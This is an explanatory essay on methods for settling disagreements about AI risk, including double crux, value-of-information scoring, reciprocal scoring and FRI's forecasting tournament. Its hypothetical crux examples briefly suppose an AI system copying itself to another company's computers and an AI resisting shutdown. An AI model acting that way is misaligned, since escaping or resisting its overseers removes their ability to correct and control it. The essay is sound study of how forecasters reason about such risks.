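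Kahneman included himself. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of priming, in which subtle cues supposedly change behaviour, such as thoughts of old age making people walk more slowly. He publicly retracted the chapter when other researchers couldn't reproduce many of these findings, but he could not think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

### Whether narrower claims are worth paying for

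Defenders of the method reply that science benefits if opponents design better experiments and make more modest claims, even if they all keep their theories, so concessions are the wrong measure of success. Kahneman thought onlookers could usually tell when a theory had serious problems, whatever the theorist said. Few priming researchers conceded anything, but graduate students learned not to build their careers on the subject.

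A recent study of political rigidity is an example of narrower claims in practice. Some psychologists think conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals do, some think the two sides are about equally rigid, and others attribute rigidity to extremists on both sides. Researchers from all three camps worked together with funding from the University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which supports scholars who disagree over politically charged questions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports that they listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and let any participant object to any of them. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

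They then asked 6,181 Americans to rate the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, showed them evidence for each statement, and asked again. In the first of two studies, liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also changed their ratings slightly less than moderates did. The whole team agreed on these results but not on how to interpret them. Some could say that conservatives had been more rigid in both studies, and others that the difference was too small to matter.

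Bowes and colleagues deliberately did not decide beforehand how big a difference in rigidity would count. Requiring at least three points would have supported those who think liberals and conservatives are equally rigid, while requiring only one would have supported those who think conservatives are more rigid. They might never have agreed on a threshold, but they would then have learned, before surveying anyone, that they partly disagreed about what "more rigid" means.

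The result still makes sweeping claims about rigid conservatives harder to defend, and it gives onlookers who expected a large difference on this kind of test good reason to expect a smaller one. Letting everyone veto measures removes bad tests, but it may also remove good ones that one side expects to count against its view. The team threw out 43 of the 44 measures, and a psychologist who trusts one of those can still believe in a large difference.

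Error Statistics' *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)* (2025) makes the related objection that data can fit one theory better than another even if the study did little to look for flaws in the better-fitting theory. Having an opponent help design the test should reduce this problem, since an opponent wants to find flaws, but it doesn't guarantee a hard test. Integrated information theory passed Cogitate's test of lasting activity partly because the rules required only one feature of an image, such as whether it was a face or an object, to show the predicted pattern. The direction a face was turned did not show the pattern, although people could see the direction the whole time.

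There is little evidence that joint projects produce better science overall. Most of the researchers who replied to Isch and colleagues rated their joint work above their other papers, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, but they were judging their own work. Nobody appears to have checked whether disputes end sooner when opponents collaborate, or whether other scientists change their views more after a joint paper than after an ordinary one.

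Even so, the defenders' reply is a good one for a funder making a decision. The funder can act on a joint result without waiting for the theorists to concede, much as the graduate students did. But this requires a dispute in which an experiment can produce an answer in time. No experiment could show the participants in FRI's project on AI risk what would happen by 2100, so they could only look for nearer-term questions whose answers would matter to both sides.

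## Cruxes: how to find them in conversation and measure them in numbers

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. For example, someone who fears an AI catastrophe might be much less worried if AI systems still couldn't run a research project on their own in 2030. Whether AI systems can do this in 2030 is then a crux for that person, though it may not be one for anyone else.

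A strong argument doesn't always supply a crux. Someone who already accepts that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe could read a brilliant essay on the subject, agree with all of it and keep the same credence.

A subject can also be important, and people can argue about it for hours, without it being a crux. In *adversarial-collab*, the data the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released from its 2023 project, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve thought it 15% likely that, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. If this happened, Eve would still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%.

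Other events would change almost anyone's mind but will probably never happen. If an AI system seized a country's power grid tomorrow, most skeptics would become far more worried. Hardly any of them expect this, so they will probably learn nothing by waiting to see whether it happens. FRI calls such an event a red flag and uses "crux" only for questions that people can expect to learn something from.

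### Looking for a shared crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a way for two people to look for a crux together. Duncan Sabien, who taught there, described the method in *Double Crux* (2017). Suppose one person believes A and the other doesn't. They look for a statement B that they also disagree about, where the believer would give up A on learning that B was false, and the doubter would accept A on learning that B was true. In Sabien's example, A is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

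Suppose Priya thinks companies should need a government licence to train the largest AI models, and Owen thinks they shouldn't. To make the disagreement specific, Owen asks which models she means, and they settle on those that cost more than $1 billion to train. Each then writes a list of cruxes without seeing the other's. Priya's list includes the claim that companies will sometimes release a model they know to be dangerous. Owen's includes the claim that they won't, and a worry that licences would shut out small companies.

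"So if you thought they'd hold dangerous models back anyway, you'd drop the licence?" Owen asks. Priya says she would, and asks whether he would support a licence if he thought they wouldn't. Before answering, Owen tries to imagine reading that a company had released a model that had failed the company's own safety test. Sabien calls this step resonating, and it is meant to catch supposed cruxes that wouldn't change the person's mind. "I'd still worry about the small companies," Owen says, "but none of them spends a billion dollars on a model. So yes, I would."

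They now have a double crux, but it is too vague to check. They repeat the steps and reach a narrower question: in the past two years, has any of the five largest AI companies released a model that had failed the company's own test for helping people make biological weapons? They can try to look that up.

Neither Priya nor Owen has changed their mind about licences yet. But they agree that there should be licences if companies release dangerous models, and that there shouldn't be if companies don't. Sabien, in the handbook version of *Double Crux*, counts this kind of agreement on if-then statements as a win.

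The method only works if both people are candid. Sabien points out that someone trying to win has a reason to hide the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes effort on the other ten. Both people also need to be curious, assume good faith, and accept that they might be wrong.

### Beliefs that rest on many reasons

Gregory Lewis argued in 2017 that most carefully considered beliefs don't have a crux. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim and has five independent reasons for it, each of which doubles the odds. The odds are then 32 to 1, for a credence of 97%. If an opponent completely refutes one reason, the odds fall to 16 to 1 and the credence only to 94%. A double crux should be rarer still, because both people's beliefs would have to depend on the same point.

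Lewis also thought the method put too much emphasis on reversing a belief. Going from 99% to 51% confidence usually matters far more than going from 51% to 49%, though only the second change reverses the belief. He recommended copying what he had seen good philosophers do. Each person gives their strongest reasons, and they first discuss the ones that seem most likely to shift somebody's credence. They move on when a topic stops being productive, and they don't expect to settle the whole disagreement.

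Eli Tyre, who was developing the method at CFAR, agreed with much of this but thought single cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed. Tyre had many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but they would all become irrelevant if he found out he was on the moon. Similarly, five reasons that seem separate may all depend on one assumption that nobody has mentioned. Tyre described someone who accepted every piece of evidence about the damage from climate change but still saw no point in cutting emissions, because they thought things were already so bad that only deliberately engineering the climate would help.

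Tyre's reply works best for practical decisions between people who want similar things, which he considered the ideal use of the method. It is less clear that it helps with a dispute as broad as the one over AI, where people differ about technology, politics and how far to trust long arguments.

Another defender suggested looking for whichever reason would shift the odds the most, even if it wouldn't reverse the belief. Lewis replied that this was good advice but no longer double crux. He also noticed that CFAR's staff disagreed about how many cruxes to expect. Sabien thought most people's beliefs usually rest on one main reason, with the others added afterwards as justification, while a colleague wrote that a typical belief has many cruxes. The number someone expects determines whether they should keep looking after finding the first.

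Lewis proposed a check on whether people are naming real cruxes. Suppose Owen is 90% confident that licences are a bad idea, and says he would certainly change his mind if companies were releasing dangerous models. For that to be true, he must be at least 90% confident that they aren't. If he is only 60% confident, he has named a strong consideration rather than a crux in Sabien's sense. Lewis expected more than a quarter of the cruxes named by trained people to fail this check, and offered five-to-one odds on it. A sponsor could run the check on paid participants at almost no cost by asking for two probabilities.

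He also worried that finding a crux could be a bad sign. If a person's whole view depends on a point that specialists treat as one among many, that person may be giving it too much weight. Two people who make the same mistake will find a double crux and feel that they have made progress.

### How little testing there has been

By Sabien's count, CFAR had taught double crux to well over a thousand people by late 2017, including those who took only short introductory classes. CFAR has published almost no evidence that the method works, and Sabien concedes in the handbook that it "has yet to receive formal study".

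A CFAR staff member released ratings from 124 workshop participants, who had each tried the method with a partner for about 20 minutes, with instructors available to help. The 49% who said they had found a double crux rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.6 for the rest. Having an interesting disagreement to discuss seems to have mattered more. People who found one easily gave an average of 8.1, and people who had more trouble gave 7.1.

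The participants had chosen to attend, often at considerable expense, and they filled in the form at the end of the class. The form had no question about whether their credences had changed.

CFAR also tried an informal comparison at one workshop. Two instructors taught double crux to half of the participants, while Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what good ones look like. Sabien reported that the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but gave no figures. He added that only the double crux group had learned to turn a disagreement into concrete predictions. That step might account for the whole difference, and it doesn't require searching for a crux.

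FRI's 2023 project was a much longer paid search for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that its staff moderated about 35 hour-long calls, in which a skeptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and then tried to come up with cruxes. Every participant was looking for cruxes, so the project can't show whether this works better than ordinary discussion.

### Two AI camps look for a disagreement

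In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

That July, Kapoor met Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, at a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future. They couldn't find one, which surprised all three.

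Authors from both sides then wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Carlini. They all thought AI systems might outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They all thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

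They disagreed about what these events would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor thought high test scores revealed little about whether AI could do a job, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* treated some of the tests as important evidence of how soon AI would automate AI research.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about AI improving itself. It expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that overcome every obstacle they point to. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles in the outside world would prevent this, but acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

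So the two camps have something close to a double crux, but it may not be settled until AI is already doing most AI research, when it would be too late to prepare. In a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Both camps still wanted measurements that could distinguish the two futures earlier, and in November 2025 they were working on some together.

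### How much one answer is worth

People who state their beliefs as probabilities can measure how much a crux matters, not just decide whether it would reverse a belief. FRI measures this with the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their credence. Let *U* be the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let *C* be a possible crux.

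Suppose someone's credence in *U* is 20%. They think *C* has a 35% chance of happening, and they would raise their credence in *U* to 28% if it did. We don't need to ask what their credence would be if *C* didn't happen, because a coherent person's possible future credences, weighted by probability, must average to their current credence. It would be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

To measure each of these moves, FRI uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It comes from the log score, a proper scoring rule that gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. If the right probability is *p*, then someone who reports *q* instead should expect to lose this much:

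*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

VOI is the average divergence between the new credence and the old one, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = *P*(*C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* given *C*), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* given not *C*), *P*(*U*))

With base-10 logarithms, the divergence between 28% and 20% is 0.00797, and the divergence between 15.7% and 20% is 0.00267. The VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, which is about 0.0045.

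That number means little without the maximum possible score for comparison. A question would reach the maximum if its answer settled *U*. Someone who gives *U* a 20% chance would gain log(1/0.2), or 0.699, on learning that the answer is yes, and log(1/0.8), or 0.097, on learning that it is no. The average is 0.2 × 0.699 + 0.8 × 0.097, or 0.217, which is the entropy of a 20% credence. The example question scores 2.08% of this maximum, a figure FRI calls the percent of maximum (POM).

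Augenblick and Rabin's measure, which adds up squared changes in credence, gives almost the same result, though it may look low for a question that would move someone up by eight points or down by four. By that measure, a person at 20% should expect 0.16 of movement in total by the time they learn the truth, and this question supplies about 2.2% of it. Most of the person's uncertainty would remain even after several more such questions.

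The table gives invented scores for four questions, all for someone at 20%.

| Question | Chance of yes | Credence in *U* after yes | Credence in *U* after no | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| A red flag | 1% | 80% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| A very good crux | 50% | 35% | 5% | 15% |
| *U* itself | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The red flag would quadruple the person's credence, but it scores slightly worse than the example question because it almost certainly won't happen. This ranking makes sense for someone deciding which questions to follow or pay forecasters to study. A government planning for emergencies might care more about the red flag, since it needs to decide in advance how it would respond.

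In FRI's 2023 project, at least half of each group had a question that scored 5–10% or more.

### Whether the answer would bring two people together

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. FRI therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between their views.

The size of the gap is the sum of the divergences between two people's credences, one in each direction. Each divergence is the log score one person would lose by adopting the other's credence if their own were right. The sum equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds, so it reflects both scales on which people compare beliefs.

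Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOD with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of doom | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of doom if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of doom if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% |

At the start they are 59 percentage points apart, or 2.17 apart in base-10 log-odds. The gap is the product of the two, 0.59 × 2.17 = 1.28. If AGI arrives, they will both be at 60% and the gap will be zero. If it doesn't, Bob will become even less worried and the gap will grow to about 1.53.

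To average these two results, FRI needs a single probability that AGI will arrive. It takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which are 99 to 1 for Alice and 1 to 99 for Bob, and gets even odds. The expected gap is then half of 1.53, or about 0.765. Subtracting this from the original gap of 1.281 gives a VOD of about 0.52. A question that closed the whole gap would have a VOD of 1.281, so this one achieves 40% of the maximum.

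FRI calls this question a convergent crux because its VOD is positive. A negative VOD would make it a divergent crux, meaning that its answer would be expected to push the two people further apart.

The AGI question isn't a double crux, because Alice would stay at 60% whatever the answer. Neither of them believes the odds are even, either. Alice is nearly sure that AGI will arrive and that Bob will adopt her view. Bob is nearly sure that it won't arrive, so he expects the gap between them to widen by 18%. The question therefore counts as convergent only if we average their contradictory forecasts.

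FRI also calculates how much one person expects the other to learn. It does this by combining Alice's probability for the event with the changes Bob says he would make. On this measure, Alice expects Bob to learn about 90 times as much as he expects to. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a large difference like this is an opportunity for a bet.

Suppose an AI system tries to copy itself to another company's computers and its developers stop it within an hour. This would be a divergent crux if one person took it as evidence that AI systems seek power, and another as evidence that people can control them. Say both think there is a 50% chance of such an incident. The first person's forecast is 20%, and would rise to 30% if the incident happened and fall to 10% if it didn't. The second person's forecast is 2%, and would fall to 1% if it happened and rise to 3% if it didn't. By FRI's measure,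 the expected gap between them is 30% larger than the present one.

A question can't be convergent if both people give it the same probability. Each person's possible future credences average out to their present credence. If both use the same chance of *C*, the difference between their credences must also average out to the present difference. FRI's measure gives extra weight to larger gaps, so the expected gap on that scale either stays the same or grows. Sabien was therefore right to require that the two people disagree about the crux as well as the original claim.

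This may explain why the two AI camps kept disagreeing. They largely agreed about what would happen in the next few years, so neither could expect events in those years to bring their views closer, although a surprise still might.

### Growing questions on trees

FRI's formulas can rank questions, but someone has to think of the questions first. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then asked for events that would change this probability significantly and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

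In a conditional tree, each event splits the future into two branches, and the next event to consider may depend on the branch. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a serious disaster by 2030. The expert would raise the estimate to 24% after a disaster and lower it to 6.5% without one. On the disaster branch, the expert might next consider whether governments respond with strict controls, and put the risk at 13% if they do and 35% if they don't. The same controls might make much less difference on the other branch.

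McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

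The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response. The second highest, 3.6%, went to a question about whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or stop at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

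The comparison shows that asking people directly for cruxes produces better cruxes than picking popular questions. This is useful but not very surprising, because people write questions for forecasting platforms about events that interest them, and the platforms don't aim for high value of information (VOI). The top question also describes an event that is already partway to the catastrophe, so an answer of yes would be very informative but would come after a great many people had died.

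The superforecasters who scored the questions also began as skeptics, while the experts were highly concerned. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that both groups learned from questions about concrete harm, but that the experts cared more about whether anyone had aligned advanced AI. They can't say whether this difference comes from the experts' knowledge or their greater concern. The method took a lot of staff time, and they suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

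### What a single question can miss

Scoring each question separately ignores the overlap between questions. If two questions each score 5% but almost always have the same answer, someone who learns both answers will have learned barely more than 5% of the maximum, because the second adds almost nothing to the first.

Questions can also matter only in combination. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening if exactly one of two rival countries has a certain AI system, and no chance otherwise. Each country independently has a 50% chance of having the system, so the overall risk is 10%. Learning whether the first country has it leaves the risk at 10% either way, and the same is true of the second. Each question therefore has a VOI of zero on its own, but learning both answers would reveal whether the risk is 20% or zero.

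Conditional trees can capture some of this, because they let the effect of one event depend on another. But in the 2023 project, FRI asked for forecasts that assumed only one event at a time, so Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how participants would react if several surprising things happened together. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using the other person's whole chain of reasoning and filling in one's own probabilities. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI did something similar with his six premises.

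People forecasting what would follow from the same answer may also have different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist attempts to shut it down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a minor malfunction that technically meets the definition.

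These two people might agree that the serious version would imply a 10% risk of catastrophe and the harmless version a 0.1% risk. If the first thinks a yes is equally likely to be either version, their conditional forecast is about 5%. If the second thinks a yes is 95% likely to be the harmless version, theirs is about 0.6%. The forecasts differ about eightfold because the two people disagree about which version is likely to occur, but the gap looks like a disagreement about how to interpret the evidence.

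Splitting the question into its serious and harmless versions would show that the two people agree. But the second person thinks the serious version is very unlikely, so for them it would probably score as a red flag rather than a crux.

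## Paying for accuracy when the truth arrives too late

In 2031, a sponsor can pay forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts about 2030 were. But the ultimate question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 can't be resolved in time to pay them for accuracy, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to be paid.

Paying forecasters once the answer is known also gives them a reason to understate the risk of extinction. Suppose a sponsor promises to pay $100 × (1 − Brier score), and a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 20%. The forecaster or their heirs will collect only if humanity survives, so the expected payment for an honest report of 20% is 0.8 × $96, or $76.80. For a report of 0%, it is 0.8 × $100, or $80. Reporting 0% maximizes the expected payment for anyone who isn't certain of extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for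 belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same incentive for someone whose manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt before payday.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. Several payment rules now use other people's answers in place of the truth. They can pay out within weeks, but they reward accuracy only if those answers are a good guide to the truth.

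### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, a sponsor divides forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at that team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

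*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which proposed the method, also explains how it can fail. In its example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all did serious modelling and said 500 million, but also if they all did a quick web search and said 100 million, or did no work and said zero. The remedy is to include at least one forecaster who everyone knows will do the work. The others then have to do it too, provided they expect everyone who does the work to reach the same answer.

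People in the dispute over AI don't expect the other team to share their estimate. Suppose you have studied the subject and put the risk at 10%, but you expect the other team's median to be 2%. The sponsor pays you $100 minus $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between your report and that median. If you're right about the median, reporting 10% leaves a gap of eight points and earns $36, while reporting 2% earns the full $100. If you think the other team's median is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the report that earns the most on average is 6%, even though nobody believes that figure.

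Forecasters have a similar reason to ignore evidence that the other team may not have seen. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But the person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to shift the median. Large teams don't help if everyone has read the article and half think it is wrong.

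Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. In one group, they offered $100 to the five most accurate people. In the reciprocal scoring group, they offered the same prizes to the five people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, they gave the prizes at random. The median error in each of the first two groups was almost a fifth of a standard deviation smaller than in the third. On a second measure, which also reflected how well people judged their own uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the truth.

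This is good evidence that people work harder when the sponsor compares them with skilled forecasters. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, not of another team like their own. The superforecasters were competing to be accurate, so ordinary participants had good reason to treat their forecasts as close to the truth. Two teams of experts who distrust each other's judgement would have less reason to do that.

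In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. When asked anonymously, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated that the difference averaged only about 15%.

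The forecasters also predicted total deaths. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual total had reached 317,000 by late September. Two teams that both predicted 110,000 would still have earned the maximum for that forecast.

### Two other stand-ins for the truth

Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person says what they think and predicts how many others will give each answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

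This can reward honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about what others think. People who put the risk from AI above 5% will usually give a higher estimate of how many others do the same than people who put it below 5% will. So people on both sides should expect the group to underestimate how common their own view is, and should expect to earn the most by stating it.

Suppose 30% of a group say the risk is above 5%, but everyone had predicted that 20% would. Each person who said "above" scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.18 with base-10 logarithms, and each person who said "below" scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.06. People also earn something for predicting the split accurately. Someone with a minority view can therefore do well, whereas reciprocal scoring would push them towards the majority.

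Like most of these schemes, the truth serum assumes that people share a prior and differ only in what they have since learned, which probably isn't true of the skeptics and the concerned. It also needs a large group and works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, so it can't directly reward someone for saying 3% instead of 4%.

It is also very hard to explain. Most researchers who use it don't try, and just tell people that they will earn the most by being honest, which is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People asked only how much they would give said 77%, but with the assurance that honesty paid they said 47%. The assurance worked, but the experiment can't show whether the formula behind it would have worked by itself. Lehmann reviewed more than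 25 payment schemes and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend any of them yet. In a test of a related scheme, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that can settle without anyone knowing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market closes, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast is then treated as the truth, because the last person has seen the most information. Earlier forecasters earn or lose money according to how far they moved the forecast toward or away from the final one. The last few receive a flat fee instead, because they might otherwise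 profit by misleading the person who sets the final forecast.

Suppose you change the forecast from 10% to 20%. Your score uses the same logarithms as before, at $1,000 a point. If the final forecast is 25%, you gain $37 ($1,000 × [0.25 × log(0.20/0.10) + 0.75 × log(0.80/0.90)]). If later forecasters go back to 10%, you lose $16. People who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, so Anna, Bob and Charlie couldn't profit by all saying zero.

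Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if they expect the others to be honest. But the proof assumes that the forecasters are fully rational, share a prior, and have pieces of evidence that are independent of one another given the truth. If skeptics and concerned people joined the same market with different priors, the final forecast would depend partly on which of them came last, so the best strategy would be to guess who was likely to turn up.

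### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) combined reciprocal scoring with payment for persuasion in the 2022 tournament that preceded its project with skeptics and concerned participants. From June to October, 169 people (89 superforecasters and 80 experts) forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the figures for the two groups, but FRI's own breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, and nine on climate.

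The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, FRI mixed the two groups in new teams. In the fourth, each team read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise its own forecasts. FRI asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. Participants wrote more than five million words.

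FRI paid for accuracy on questions it could settle by 2030. For later dates, it asked people for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and it rewarded only the predictions. This removed the pressure to shift one's own forecast towards the crowd, but it gave no direct reward for honesty on the most important answers, such as a person's own probability of extinction by 2100. One superforecaster understood the rule differently, thinking that FRI would compare people's own forecasts with the median, and worried that this encouraged groupthink.

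Participants could also earn bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others and made those people's forecasts more accurate, but they earned nothing extra for being persuaded themselves. For forecasts of extinction by 2100, nobody could tell whether persuasion had made a forecast more accurate. The same superforecaster recalled not paying much attention to these bonuses.

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. After the tournament, it surveyed many of the participants again and asked what difference it would make if AGI arrived by 2070.

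| Median forecast of the risk from AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by 2100, in the later survey | 2% | 0.225% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, in the later survey | 6% | 1% |

In the later survey, assuming that AGI would arrive narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about something else.

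The figures may depend on how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for them, and a payment for honesty can't do much for someone who has no settled number to report. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An FRI employee, commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the tournament's participants to be less easily swayed than the public, but FRI hadn't tested this.

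### The people who predicted others best

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the AI experts, the fifth with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

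If people who predict others well are also better at predicting the world, that is a reason to believe the superforecasters' lower figures. Some evidence supports this link on short-range questions. But both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters predicted others better overall only because they were better at predicting each other. Many of them knew one another and had spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may just have known what their friends thought.

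People also tend to assume that others agree with them. In a tournament where more than half of the participants were superforecasters with low estimates, that assumption would often be right for someone with a low estimate and wrong for someone with a high one. Low estimates could therefore go with good scores even if neither group knew more about AI than the other. The superforecasters did score better, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated short-run AI progress by more than the experts did.

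### Why they didn't converge

The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI. FRI had expected discussion to bring their views closer, but even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

Some participants did change their minds. One expert recalled convincing quite a few people that the risks were higher, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. A superforecaster who had put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control at 0.01% raised it to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count. In both cases, people learned something they hadn't considered, which happens less often after months of argument.

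Several participants blamed a lack of effort. The experts and superforecasters had been working for months by the time FRI put them together, and FRI no longer required them to post in the discussions. One participant wrote in a comment on FRI's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. They described the rest of the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls because they had never changed their mind in a comment thread.

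Others doubted the experts. One superforecaster, who saw only a small part of the tournament, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and claimed to know as much about AI risk as any expert they met. That impression gave them little reason to defer to the experts, but it can't explain why the experts also ignored the superforecasters, whose forecasting records were public.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give more weight to bias. They argue that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

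The first pattern is weak evidence for bias. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because people who had listened carefully for four months should have had a fairly good idea of what the others thought. But it concerns only one side, and the skeptics hardly changed their views either.

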